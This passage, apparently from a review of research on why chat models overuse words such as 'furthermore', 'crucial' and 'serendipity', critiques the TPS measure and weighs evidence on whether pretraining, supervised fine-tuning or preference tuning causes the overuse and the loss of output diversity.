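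Juzek and colleagues later designed a measure for individual words, the Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS). It uses the share of 50-word stretches that contain a word in human text (H), in the base model's output (B) and in the instruct model's output (I):

TPS = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

TPS is the instruct model's excess use of a word over people or over the base model, whichever is smaller, minus any overuse already present in the base model. In the paper's example, a word appears in 10% of stretches of human text, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the instruct model's. The instruct model's excess is 0.10 over people and 0.08 over the base model, and the base model's overuse is 0.02, so TPS is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. If the base model had used the word in 18% of stretches, TPS would be 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06.

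They applied the measure to the Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi families. The table gives their averages across the six.

| Word | Base models' excess over people | Instruct models' excess over people | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| furthermore | not in the top 20 | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| additionally | not in the top 20 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| highlight (verb) | not in the top 20 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
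| crucial | not in the top 20 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| suggest | 0.096 | 0.093 | not in the top 20 |

Nearly all the overuse of "furthermore" and "crucial" appeared after the base stage. But the base models already overused "suggest" about as much as the instruct models did, so later training isn't needed to explain that overuse.

A model can overuse "suggest" even if its pretraining text wasn't full of the word. Juzek and colleagues made every model choose its most probable next token each time. If "suggest" is the most likely verb after "These results", a model run this way will use it nearly every time, even if it learned the correct human rate.

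Whether training after the base stage made the models' vocabulary less human depended on which words were counted. When Juzek and colleagues counted all words and punctuation, five of the six instruct models were closer to human usage than their base versions. When they counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the trend reversed in four families and weakened in the others. But the instruct models' largest excesses were in grammatical words such as "these" and "to", so overuse isn't limited to content words.

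Juzek and colleagues present TPS as a way to isolate the effect of preference learning. But their instruct models had been through both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning, and the formula doesn't include the model between those two stages, so it can't separate their effects. The invented figures below show three training histories that give the same TPS, assuming people use the word in 10% of stretches of text.

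| What happened | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT caused the whole rise | 12% | 20% | 20% | 0.06 |
| Preference tuning caused the whole rise | 12% | 12% | 20% | 0.06 |
| Preference tuning partly reversed the rise | 12% | 26% | 20% | 0.06 |

The last history is realistic, because OLMo 3.1 32B, when asked to pick a word, chose "serendipity" most often after SFT and less often after each later stage. Comparing only the base and finished models would have made the remaining rise look like an effect of preference tuning. The Llama 2 comparison has the same problem, because Llama 2 Chat had also been through both SFT and preference tuning. Juzek and colleagues suggest checking the measure against OLMo's training data, which is public.

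### Changes in writing before preference tuning

Nik Khah and Bahreini did examine the stage in between, but they measured how predictable short stories were to an outside model, not individual words. Almost all of the change in predictability for OLMo-2's and Zephyr's stories came at SFT.

The same models' preferences as judges barely changed. Even for the pairs of stories that differed most, the data are consistent with an increase of at most about 5 percentage points in their preference for the more predictable story.

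So training can change how a model writes without giving it a matching preference when it judges. If this is also true of words, a model could overuse "underscore" but score other models' answers the same with or without the word. Testing a chat model as a judge would then be a poor way to find out why it uses the word.

The result is limited evidence about overused words. The models in both families have only about seven billion parameters, the texts were stories, and predictability is almost the opposite of using rare, ornate words. The judges were also ordinary language models, not the reward models or raters whose choices shaped the training, so their lack of preference doesn't show that those choices were neutral.

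DPO may also have changed the stories more than the outside model's results showed. For each story, Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted the surprise of the family's base model from that of its finished model. A lower figure means the story is closer to what the family's training added to the base model. For OLMo-2, the average was 0.434 for the base model's stories, −0.121 after SFT and −0.567 after DPO. DPO therefore moved the stories considerably closer to the finished model's style, even though they were no more predictable to the outside model. A rise in unusual favourite words could produce this pattern, but Nik Khah and Bahreini did not count words.

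Different chat models share some of that style. Stories that had become more familiar to one family's finished model had generally become more familiar to the other's too, with correlations of 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's. A shared style may also explain why ChatGPT's abstracts were so predictable to Llama 2 Chat, even though different companies made the two models.

The apparent importance of SFT depends on what researchers measure. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) used the same three stages of Zephyr, sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped similar answers. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 for the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO, so each stage reduced variety by about the same amount. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026), Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 made random choices, such as picking a lucky number. Their answers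 changed most during SFT, but probability kept concentrating on fewer options during preference tuning.

It also depends on the training examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages. The developers trained Think on step-by-step reasoning from two other models, and Instruct on examples from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's average effect across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

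| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed little from Think, perhaps because SFT had left little to remove. Comparing Think with Instruct isn't a perfect test of the examples, since Instruct started from the version of Think that had already been through SFT. But it does show that a small change at DPO in Think is not evidence that DPO has little effect on Instruct or in general.

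### Whether favourite words replace their synonyms

Training can make a model's outputs more alike in meaning without making their wording more alike. Karouzos and colleagues also measured lexical diversity by counting distinct words and phrases of up to five words, with a correction for length. It stayed about the same or rose while diversity of meaning fell. In Think's stories, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

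This is evidence against the simplest form of the narrowing explanation, in which training reduces variety of every kind and the most likely word always replaces its alternatives. But it doesn't show that models still vary their choice between synonyms. A model can use many different phrases overall and still write "underscores" wherever a person might write "highlights" or "stresses". Testing for this requires comparing how often the model uses each synonym at each stage of training.

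SFT doesn't have to reduce variety either. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on enough examples, all four came close to the human rate. On programming tasks, some models started out more varied than people and others less varied, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level.

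A model that has learned its examples well should use each word about as often as it appears in them. If SFT on plenty of human writing still produced overuse of "intricate", the likely causes would be too little training or a mismatch between the examples and the task. If the examples came from an older chat model that overused the word, successful training would reproduce the overuse.

### Copied examples and habits from pretraining

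A word that first becomes common during SFT didn't necessarily come from the SFT examples. Training a model to answer questions can also bring out a tendency that the base model already had.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this with metaphors. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. For four of the five, the trained model still favoured one comparison, such as a river for time, which it can't have copied from the new examples.

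Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each topic:

- When the added comparison was already the model's favourite, it appeared in 48 to 92% of new metaphors.
- When it was the model's sixth most common choice, it appeared in only 1 to 12%.
- When it was an odd comparison with food, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't learn it. For time, this took five to seven repetitions of the same example.

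If words behave similarly, a few SFT examples with "underscore" could greatly increase its use in a model that already tends to use it, but would have little effect on a word the model is very unlikely to produce. But real SFT datasets have millions of examples, so even a word the base model rarely uses can appear far more than seven times. The experiment was also about ideas, and choosing between synonyms may work differently.

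Parikh found a similar pattern in one-word answers. "Serendipity" appears in only 395 of OLMo's 2.15 million SFT examples, yet it became the model's most common answer after SFT. Some of those examples may have had more influence than others. In the examples that teach the model to use software tools, an imaginary random-word generator returns "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. A simple count across the whole dataset could miss a small group of examples like this.

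"Serendipity" was by far the most common answer when 105 language models were asked to pick a word. Pretraining frequency doesn't explain its popularity, since it ranks only 113th among the 122 different answers by frequency in ordinary text. But pretraining can create a preference that doesn't show up in raw frequency. Parikh asked three base models to rank the most popular answers in 96 categories, such as trees and tools. Depending on the base model, chat models' most common answer already ranked first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

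The evidence on signature words also counts against the explanation that models overuse words simply because they are frequent in the training data. Juzek and Ward found that ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts used these words far more often than PubMed, abstracts from other sciences, Wikipedia, or a collection of mostly news text. A base model could still have learned to associate "intricate" with polished, expert-sounding prose. If SFT then teaches it to write that kind of prose by default, it would use the word more often even if the word were rare in the SFT examples.

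Later training can also remove a habit that the base model had. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in essays by twelve chat models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per thousand words, and the instruct version used none. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62 and DeepSeek V3 used 6.95, compared with an average of 3.23 in a sample of published human essays. Freeburg attributes the differences to RLHF, but like the Llama 2 comparison, the study can't rule out SFT as the cause. It also includes a base version for only one of the twelve models, so the others may have started with very different habits.

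Researchers could separate imitation from pretraining by training two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with human answers and the other with an older chat model's answers. If only the second copy overused "underscore", imitation would be the likely cause. If both did, the base model's own tendencies would be a better explanation, as long as the human answers used the word at a normal rate. Neither copy would undergo preference tuning, so raters' taste could affect the result only through its earlier influence, if any, on the older model.
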